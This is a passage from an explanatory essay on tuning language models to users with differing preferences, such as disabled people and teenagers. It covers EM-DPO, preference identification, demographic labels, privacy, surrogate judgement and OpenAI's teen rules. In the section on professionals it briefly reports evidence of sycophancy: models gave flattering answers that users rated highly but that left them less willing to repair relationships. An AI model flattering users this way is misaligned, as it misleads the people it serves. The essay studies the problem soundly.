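Then it tunes every copy with DPO, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that copy's type, and updates its estimate of each type's share of raters. Suppose there are two types of equal size and a rater has made three choices. The first type's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. The second type's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The rater belongs to the first type with probability 0.336/0.396, or about 85 per cent, so her comparisons count mostly towards tuning the first model.

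Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated raters from four countries. They created 1,500 raters for training. Each answered 32 survey questions, with answers drawn at random according to the percentages in a real poll from one country. The table gives the percentage of test choices predicted correctly, using the tuned model that suited each country best.

| | Britain (15% of data) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
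|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| EM-DPO, countries hidden | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Separate models, countries known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

Britain, the smallest group, gained about three points from EM-DPO. The other countries gained little or lost slightly, and even training a separate model for each known country raised the average by only about one point. The researchers emphasized reward margins more, and EM-DPO did better on those, but a larger margin can also mean that a model is more confident in the same predictions. The simulation also suited the method, since its raters belonged to four types and had no other lasting differences.

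Choosing the best model for each country also requires knowing which country each user comes from. For users whose type is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models into one. They define a group's regret as the reward it would get from its own best model minus the reward it gets from the shared one, and try to minimize the largest regret. In the earlier example, answer A gives group 2 a regret of two points and answer B gives group 1 a regret of four, so A is better. Adding 5 to all of group 1's rewards doesn't change its regret, because the 5 cancels out in the subtraction.

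This lowered the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on a second dataset, about personality. When raters are inconsistent, regret has the opposite weakness to loss. Guessing makes a firm preference look weak. A preference that would appear as a reward gap of 2.6 at a kappa of 0.75 appears as a gap of 0.5 at a kappa of 0.06. The inconsistent group would therefore seem to have little to lose, and the shared model could neglect it.

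### Why a choice of three can reveal what a choice of two hides

EM-DPO can separate types only if the data show differences between them. Suppose half of a population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones just as strongly. If each person makes a single comparison, long answers will beat short ones half the time, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains however many people take part, because the two opposite preferences average to 50 per cent on every pair.

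A third option can break the tie. Say that people who like length give short, medium and long answers rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the others give them 2, 0 and −2. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several answers makes the chance of choosing each one proportional to e^reward, which gives:

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like long answers, half like short ones | 44% | 12% | 44% |
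| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The unpopularity of the medium answer shows that the population is divided. People only need to pick a favourite, not rank all three answers. In econometrics, Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012 that, more generally, such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences. Their result requires an unlimited number of people, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, answers that vary enough in those features, and no link between a person's type and the answers they see. The choices identify only the mix of preferences in the population, and one choice may reveal little about a particular person's type.

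To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user choose once between phrases. The figures are again percentages of choices predicted correctly.

| | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices of two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
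| EM-DPO, choices of three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, types known, more data | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Using three options improved results for the opposing pair, as the theory predicts, but made them slightly worse for the third personality. The results were still far below those with known types. A choice among three also gives more information than a choice between two, so resolving the ambiguity may not account for all of the gain.

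Two-way choices can also work if each person makes enough of them. Someone who likes long answers will keep choosing them, while someone indifferent to length won't. The number of varied comparisons each person must make grows with the number of features in the reward, and realistic reward models have very many. Either approach would be demanding for the German participants, because they already struggled with two texts and a third would increase their reading by half.

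### What a developer must know to build one fair model

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that even a developer who wants only a shared model can't avoid all this, at least if the goal is the model that maximises the average reward across types of user. That average depends on how many people prefer an answer and how strongly each of them prefers it, but anonymous comparisons show only how many.

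Two hypothetical crowds compare a detailed answer with a plain one. In the first, everyone chooses the detailed answer with probability 0.528. In the second, 70 per cent of people choose it with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.01. Both crowds choose it 52.8 per cent of the time, so their anonymous data are identical. But the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.11 in the first crowd, which favours the detailed answer, and −0.61 in the second, which favours the plain one. A method that uses only these data therefore cannot give the right result for both crowds.

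Because DPO counts choices rather than averaging rewards, it can also favour an answer that few people strongly want. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium summaries first because they win more comparisons.

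A little information about raters helps. If the developer knows which two comparisons came from the same person, it can see whether people who choose detail once tend to choose it again, and so estimate how much preferences vary. The paper uses this variance to correct the probability that DPO assigns to each choice:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) × V

Here h is the gap between the rewards implied by the model, V is the variance of that gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In a small simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. But the correction is an approximation, so even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee the best model.

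The paper then covers what a developer could do with much richer data, in which one member of every type judges every pair. It gives a version of DPO that is consistent, meaning that it reaches the best model as the data grow without limit, but this version learns only from pairs on which all the types agree.

Suppose three types choose answer A with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. All three choose A in 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 14.4 per cent of cases, and all choose B in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio of these figures is 0.94, which equals the sum of the three types' log-odds. Dividing it by three gives the correct average reward gap, but the method discards the 80 per cent of cases in which the types disagree. If ten types each found the two answers equally good, they would all agree in only about one case in 500.

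The paper proves that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that tunes the model directly on such comparisons must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, equally common types, and a loss that depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the tuned and reference models give the answers.

The researchers tested their loss by tuning Llama 3 8B on the choices of three artificial types of user, who preferred long, short and medium texts respectively. Agreement with the average reward was 71.7 per cent with their loss and 67.4 per cent with DPO on anonymous data. To build the training set, they redrew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed. The comparison therefore leaves out the judgements that a real developer would have to collect and discard.

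A developer can use all its data if it gives up direct tuning. It can train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the comparisons with the result, and then apply DPO. This takes more training and storage. The developer also has to learn what each group wants before it can build the shared model, and by then it has most of what it needs to build the variants.

### Whether demographic labels predict what a person wants

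All of this is worth doing only if group labels help predict what the people in the group think. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a Llama 3 8B model to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an ID number for that person.

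When the model predicted how familiar raters would rate new texts, demographic details helped slightly and each rater's ID number helped much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. Demographic details were almost useless for raters the model had never seen, which is the situation a developer faces with a new user.

Orlikowski and colleagues then examined the small gain for familiar raters. It was largest for people with a unique combination of details, while people with common combinations gained little or nothing. The model had apparently used the details to recognise individuals and learned hardly anything about women or graduates as groups.

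This doesn't contradict Ali and colleagues' finding that demographic groups differ on average, because differences as small as the ones they found barely help predict one person's rating. However, as Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographic details predicted ratings better than raters' identification numbers did.

The evidence also comes from ratings of single texts, not choices between a model's answers, and covers only four broad attributes. Blindness affects what makes a good image description much more directly than age affects what counts as polite. A label may therefore be useful when it describes a need relevant to the task. Even then, a developer should check whether the label predicts the choices of new members of the group. The German researchers' data had too few consistent raters to allow much of a check.

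Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is even less reliable. Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average with how far instruction-tuned models shifted their ratings when told to answer as a member of that group. Ratings ran from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Actual difference | Models' shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
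| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Black raters, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The models' predictions overstated one difference, showed a second that didn't exist, reversed the third and nearly missed the fourth. More detailed profiles didn't solve the problem. For offensiveness ratings, telling a model to answer as a Black woman moved its predictions further from the real ratings than any other profile of gender and race. Larger models were no easier to steer towards a group's ratings. When models without instruction tuning were given a profile, their predictions generally moved closer to every group's ratings, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes the problem. They warn developers not to treat demographic prompts as a substitute for recruiting people from the groups themselves.

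### The privacy cost of knowing who belongs

A developer must know which raters belong to a group to build a variant for it, and must know or guess which users belong to the group to deliver it. For the groups in this field, that can mean holding records of disability or mental illness. The answers may also disclose membership, since someone reading over a user's shoulder could infer it from a page of Leichte Sprache or from directions given as clock positions.

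Removing names from the ratings only partly protects raters' privacy. Occhipinti and colleagues sorted people into two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education, which makes 144 combinations. Their offensiveness data had 251 raters, fewer than two per combination on average. The model in *Beyond Demographics* learned to use rare combinations as if they were identification numbers, and a person with access to the data could identify raters the same way. The risk is greater in a study like VL-GuideData, which had eight blind and low-vision participants, seven of them men.

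Methods that discover types from choices don't need to ask anyone about a disability, but they may infer one that a person chose not to mention. They also work best with many linked choices per person, and a long record of choices can help identify the person who made them. The correction in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* needs less linked data, only pairs of comparisons from the same anonymous rater.

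A developer can ask users what they need instead of which group they belong to. A setting for short sentences and common words would suit many people with intellectual disabilities, but language learners and tired readers might choose it too, so choosing it reveals less about a user. Users can also decide for themselves whether to use the variant, and change their minds. Raters don't have the same protection, because a developer who wants judgements from people with intellectual disabilities must first identify them.

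## Who should define the target: users, professionals, stand-ins or developers

A setting for short sentences lets users choose a version of a model, but somebody has already decided which versions exist, what counts as short and what a simplified text may leave out. Users, professionals, stand-ins and developers can each give a reason why they should make these decisions. These are different kinds of reasons, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

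### Users: autonomy and experience

The argument from autonomy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An adult has the right to decide matters that mainly affect her own life, even if someone else would decide more wisely.
2. The way a model answers questions about her own letters, journeys or job mainly affects her own life.
3. She therefore has the right to set the standard for those answers.

Users can also argue from experience. Living with a disability teaches people things that others find hard to learn, such as which landmarks they can find with a cane, so disabled users' judgements are more likely to be right.

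These arguments support different arrangements. Autonomy gives a blind woman authority over the descriptions she hears. But if she rates answers for training, she also shapes what other blind people hear, and her autonomy gives her no authority over that. Autonomy is therefore a reason to let each user choose or adjust a variant of the model. The case for recruiting blind raters depends instead on what they know.

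The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives both arguments some legal backing. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity (the standing to hold rights and make legally binding decisions) on an equal basis with others, and states must provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace guardians who decide in a person's "best interests" with support for the person's own decisions. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences. Similar reasoning applies to rating sentences, although that is not an exercise of legal capacity. By this reasoning, the inconsistent choices in the German simplification study would be a reason to give readers easier comparisons before handing the decision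 to experts.

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, when making decisions that concern them. In 2018 the committee that monitors the convention distinguished organisations led by disabled people from those that only provide services to them or speak for them. A panel of simplification experts would not satisfy this duty. But the convention binds states, not companies, and the United States has signed it without ratifying it. A German ministry that commissions a simplification tool arguably has to consult the people who will read its output, while an American company that sells one has no such duty under the treaty.

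Researchers can measure whether experience changes people's judgements. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to each rate up to ten comments on a scale of 1 to 10, and had four language models rate all 200.

| Average rating | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
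|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled participants rated the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled participants did, or roughly half a standard deviation. The two groups gave the other comments almost the same scores, so the disabled participants were not simply harsher raters. Some of the largest gaps between disabled people and models were over compliments. Disabled participants gave a remark praising someone's fashion sense "even though you can't see" an average toxicity score of 8.40, while Gemini gave it 2.60. Claude made the opposite mistake with a comment warning that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, rating it 6.6 for ableism, compared with 1.33 from disabled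 participants.

Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations, and many found them vague or judgemental. One comment was a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair. Gemini called it "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought people who say this may not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently. A well-meaning outsider might have preferred Gemini's harsher explanation.

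Phutane and colleagues found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had objected to them, so the collection favours remarks that disabled people already considered offensive. The models also date from 2024. More fundamentally, a difference in judgement doesn't show who is right. The reaction of the people a remark targets matters a great deal in judging whether it is demeaning, but experience of disability gives a rater no such advantage in checking whether a simplified letter has kept the right date.

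### Whether users' preferences have adapted to poor options

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. It happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately giving up a goal. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described a woman at an Indian brick kiln who accepted that men earned more and that only men could be promoted. Nussbaum concluded that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of justice. She proposed a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, that societies should secure for everyone, whether or not people ask for them.

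If users' preferences have adapted in this way, tuning a model on those preferences could preserve the conditions that shaped them. In the study by Jang and colleagues, five of the autistic workers who tried GPT-4 had nobody else to rely on for such advice, so they may have praised it partly because they were used to so little help. A blind person who has only heard one-line captions may think they are long enough.

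Elizabeth Barnes, a disabled philosopher, argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016) that using this idea to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone's preferences adjust to circumstances, and observers call the result a distortion only when they already believe the circumstances are bad. If a disabled person says she is content and someone discounts this because disability must be a misfortune, no testimony could count against that belief. Barnes adds that people would reject the same reasoning if someone used it to dismiss gay people's contentment with being gay.

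Her reply is a stronger defence of preferences about being disabled than of preferences about services. A blind woman may be right that blindness is no misfortune and still underestimate how good an image description could be. A developer can test for this by giving people time with better alternatives and then asking again what they prefer. Elster treated a reversal as a sign that the original preference was an adaptation, since a fox who can suddenly reach the grapes will want them. If users still prefer short captions after a month with detailed ones, the developer has much less reason to doubt that preference. The test doesn't require judging whether disability is bad, but someone has to think of the alternative and build it.

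### Professionals: knowledge of outcomes

Professionals can accept that users choose their own goals and still claim authority over advice. People usually ask for advice because they want a result, such as keeping a job or repairing a friendship. A professional has seen how similar advice turned out for many people, while a user rates an answer before she knows the result. The professional's judgement should therefore be a better guide than the user's rating to what she wants. The evidence on sycophancy supports part of this argument, because people rated flattering answers more highly even though those answers made them less willing to repair a relationship.

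The usual objection is paternalism, overriding someone's choice for her own good. But John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. In the same way, a user who accepts flattering advice because she believes it is sound has not chosen bad advice, and training the model to be frank gives her what she was asking for.

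Mill's example works because nobody doubts what the man wants. A job coach may know that an autistic worker who stops hiding her traits is likely to lose her job, but whether she should hide them depends on how much she values the job compared with the strain of pretending. If a profession defines success as clients behaving less autistically, advice that achieves this will look effective in its outcome data, whether or not the clients wanted it.

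Professionals can also be wrong about outcomes. In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues asked American emergency care providers to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 per cent of people with such an injury said they were. These providers treat people soon after the injury and rarely see their later lives, which may explain the gap, though some would attribute it to adaptive preferences. Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen called a related problem "the clinician's illusion" in 1984. Clinicians see people with long-lasting problems more often than those who recover, so they come to expect worse outcomes than most people have.

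Professionals have the strongest claim to define the target when the goal is clear and they have followed people long enough to know what works. A therapist, for example, has a stronger claim to reject a reply that misses a suicide risk than to choose which of two safe replies a client should receive.

### Stand-ins: necessity

The argument for using stand-ins is that the model needs some judgements that members of the target group can't supply, and that a careful guess is better than none, even if stand-ins aren't the best judges. This justifies using them only for those judgements. Researchers can test whether such guesses actually help.

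Medical researchers have studied this question for decades, because relatives often have to choose treatment for patients who can't speak for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates predicted the answers correctly 68 per cent of the time. If patients had accepted and refused treatment equally often, the kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be 0.36. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

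Some of these errors are systematic. Fagerlin and colleagues reported in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'. Sighted annotators may make the same mistake when they guess what a blind person wants to hear, and averaging more annotators would not remove an error they share. Most surrogates were close relatives, while an annotator may never have met anyone from the target group. But an annotator only has to guess what suits the group in general, which may be easier than predicting one person's choice about resuscitation.

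Later work has looked for better predictors than relatives' guesses. Shalowitz and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a simple rule based on what most people want would predict patients' choices about as well as their relatives did. Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a predictor that would also use a patient's characteristics, such as age. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed but did not test tuning a language model on a person's own writings and medical records. The 2007 result is more immediately useful to developers because it suggests that asking a modest number of blind people what they generally prefer could replace many guesses by sighted annotators.

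Puchalski and colleagues found in 2000 that most of the seriously ill or elderly patients they asked would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have them follow the patient's own stated preference. A relative can therefore have authority because the patient trusts her, even if she sometimes guesses the patient's wishes wrong. A paid annotator has no such relationship with the people she stands in for, so her authority depends entirely on how well she guesses their preferences.

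### Developers: responsibility and fair procedures

Developers can argue that someone has to settle conflicts between these claims. They know what their models can do, they see problems across all their users, and courts may hold them responsible for harm. But a company also gains when people keep using its product and loses when they sue, so it may allow too much flattery or forbid useful answers that carry a legal risk. Responsibility for harm is a good reason to let a developer block dangerous answers, but not to let it decide how a model should describe a blind person's kitchen to her.

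Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for legitimacy in the way people reach a decision. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, he argues, so developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. He considers three ways to find them:

- **Overlapping consensus:** people may agree on a principle, such as a human right, for different reasons.
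- **A veil of ignorance:** people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.
- **Social choice:** people vote, or someone combines their views by another agreed method.

Human rights can establish a duty to consult disabled people, but they don't settle details such as how long a model's sentences should be. In a vote of all users, small groups would be outnumbered. The veil of ignorance is more useful here. Someone who didn't know whether she would be blind or sighted would probably want sighted people to check descriptions for accuracy and blind people to decide what makes them useful. But whoever runs this thought experiment has to imagine what blind people want, just as a stand-in does. Consulting blind people avoids that problem, although a company can consult people and still keep every decision for itself, as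 OpenAI did in its public-input exercise.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton question whether preferences should be the target at all. People often form preferences on the spot and may hold values that they can't rank on a single scale, so a rating captures only part of what matters to them. The paper proposes that developers align a system with standards for its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate. For example, a good tutor sometimes refuses to give the answer, and a student who wanted it has no grounds for complaint.

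A standard based on the model's role can justify ignoring a preference without assuming that a professional knows better. But someone has to define the role. The clinicians behind TD-DPO had a clear idea of what a good teacher of autistic children does, and some autistic adults would reject it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that such a standard fails their test because people with a stake in it didn't help negotiate it. A developer could ask members of the target group to help write the standard, then ask raters whether an answer meets it instead of which answer they like.

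*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, 2024) addresses how much an individual user should be able to change. It proposes three levels of control. Governments set limits that nobody can remove, organisations add their own rules within those limits, and users adjust whatever remains. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a partly similar structure, with red-line principles and a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions.

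Who controls each choice matters a great deal to a target group. A developer can reasonably ban a model from helping users harm others. If the developer also fixes tone or length, a user with an unusual need can't change them, even though her choice would harm nobody. A developer should therefore have to justify each choice it removes from users. It will sometimes be able to, because personalisation has risks too, including answers that only repeat a user's own views.

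### Who speaks for a divided group

Consulting a group is harder when its members disagree. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, examined 900 questions from three tests of models' common sense. One question is what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid, and the official answer is "full stomach". For a person with long COVID, "indigestion" may be the better answer. Five of the researchers marked questions whose official answer would be very unlikely to hold for a person with autism, long COVID or impaired vision. For each condition, two of the five had it themselves. The following table shows the results for one of the tests.

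| CommonsenseQA, 300 questions | Marked by at least one person with the condition | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Long COVID | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| Impaired vision | 2.0% | 0% |

A developer who required both annotators to agree would have removed about six questions on the grounds of autism, while one who accepted either annotator's objection would have removed about 26. On this test, the two autistic annotators agreed more (kappa of 0.29) than the non-autistic ones did (0.01), but those with impaired vision agreed no more than chance would predict. Halevy and colleagues suggest that this is because glasses correct these annotators' sight in most situations, so the problems each one notices depend on what that person does. These annotators would poorly represent people who can't see at all, even though the same label covers both groups.

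Representative organisations can help define the target because their members can question and replace their leaders. But people who speak little or can't easily attend meetings may have no say in them. Many people also belong to more than one group. In the study by Phutane and colleagues, 95 of the 170 disabled people reported more than one disability. A blind person with a learning disability might need a shorter description than most blind people would like.

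If users disagree about length or tone, a developer can let each of them choose, without needing a representative to settle it. Organisations matter more for decisions that individuals can't make separately, such as what a dataset should include, how to protect raters' privacy and which default a new user receives. When one member reports that an answer is degrading or dangerous, a developer should investigate even if the majority saw nothing wrong, because that member may have a need that the others don't share.

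### When a model speaks as the group does

A developer could also tune a model to use a group's own way of speaking. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) note in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* that people in conversation tend to adopt each other's words and sentence structures, which makes communication easier. A model that did the same could help older people, who may find it harder to work out unfamiliar words from context, or people reading in a second language.

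A group's average can mislead because its members differ. In research that Knoeferle and colleagues cite, some older people spoke to a dialogue system as they would to a person, while others gave it short commands. A model that spoke simply to everyone over 70 would patronise many of them. Stereotypes can also mislead. In another study, women spoke only slightly more than men (about 16,200 words a day compared with about 15,700), despite the stereotype that women talk much more.

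A model that accurately imitates a user's language can still put them at a disadvantage. A migrant writing to a court needs the court's language, and a model that always matched her own would make her letter sound less competent than it could. It would also give her less practice with the vocabulary that officials and employers expect. Using dialect is also risky because automatic moderation sometimes mistakes African American English for abuse, as Phutane and colleagues note. Yet if the model always answers in standard English, users may gradually drop their own ways of speaking.

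Knoeferle and colleagues suggest letting users choose, for example between a model that teaches a formal style and one that talks like a conversation partner. They review earlier studies and provide no new data, so it is unclear how often imitating users' way of speaking would do harm. Letting people choose for each task would at least avoid assuming that they want to write to a judge the way they speak to friends.

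### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI's treatment of users under 18 shows how these claims work out in an existing product. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, while its internal motto for adults is to treat them "like adults". It has turned this policy into a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in three steps.

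| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT begins estimating which users are under 18 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and tightens the principles on emotional attachment |

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting safety first, encouraging offline support, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and being transparent. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, dieting, sexual roleplay and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI showed the principles to outside experts before publishing them, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The company also takes advice from an expert council on well-being and a network of physicians. Its announcements don't mention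 consulting teenagers about the rules. According to Aryan's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens with added safety, parental controls*, an OpenAI official did cite the company's own consumer research, but the finding she described, that students use ChatGPT the most, doesn't show what rules they would choose.

The August 2026 changes, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), go further. The model must now avoid romantic language, must not lead teenagers to depend on it emotionally, and must not suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, a reminder can direct her to a mode that asks guiding questions. Teenagers also receive reminders to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive warnings in some high-risk situations. Both the teenager and the parent must agree to link their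 accounts, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot*.

The homework reminder is a good example of a standard for a social role. Many students would rate a finished answer above a guiding question, but they would probably accept that a tutor who always does the work is a bad tutor. The rules on attachment are harder to justify this way. Republic World cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's media use, in which more than 70 per cent of American teenagers turned to chatbots for companionship. Some may do so because they are lonely, and their preference would then be adaptive in Nussbaum's sense. But adults could also be assuming that such companionship is bad, as Barnes says people do about disability. Asking teenagers why they use chatbots this way and tracking how they fare would help to distinguish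 adaptive preferences from adult prejudice.

Professionals have a stronger claim to define the target for minors than for adults, because minors have weaker rights to decide for themselves. There is still a duty to listen to minors. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in matters that affect them, and to have adults give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. The United States has not ratified this convention either. A 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT every day may also know which warnings her friends ignore.

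The professionals' argument also depends on evidence about outcomes, and there is still little of it. OpenAI bases its rules on research into how adolescents differ from adults in judging risk and controlling impulses. That research makes the precautions plausible but doesn't show that they work. OpenAI now publishes tests of its models on sensitive subjects in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Those tests measure whether answers meet standards for teenagers, and a model could pass them all without any teenager being better off. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wants evidence that the protections work, according to Proton, a company that sells privacy software. OpenAI also has a legal reason to be cautious, since it faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT harmed children, according to Arab News' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails to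 tackle safety risks*.

To apply the rules, OpenAI has to decide who is a teenager. Its age-prediction system may consider the topics a person discusses, when and how they use the account, and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The system can overrule the date of birth the person gave. When a person's age is uncertain, the system applies the teenage version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the image or document within seven days.

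OpenAI admits that the system makes mistakes but does not give an error rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. The teenage version would then have 90 teenage users and 45 adult users, so a third would be adults. If a more cautious system identified 95 per cent of teenagers but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of adults, it would have 95 teenage users and 90 adult users, so nearly half would be adults.

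Most of these adults could correct the mistake in a few minutes, but they would have to notice it, understand the instructions and be willing to share a photograph or document. An adult with an intellectual disability might find this difficult. OpenAI has published no figures by disability, so we don't know whether the system flags these adults more often than others. If it does, a rule designed to protect children would also take choices away from adults with intellectual disabilities, even though Article 12 was written to secure their equal right to make those choices.
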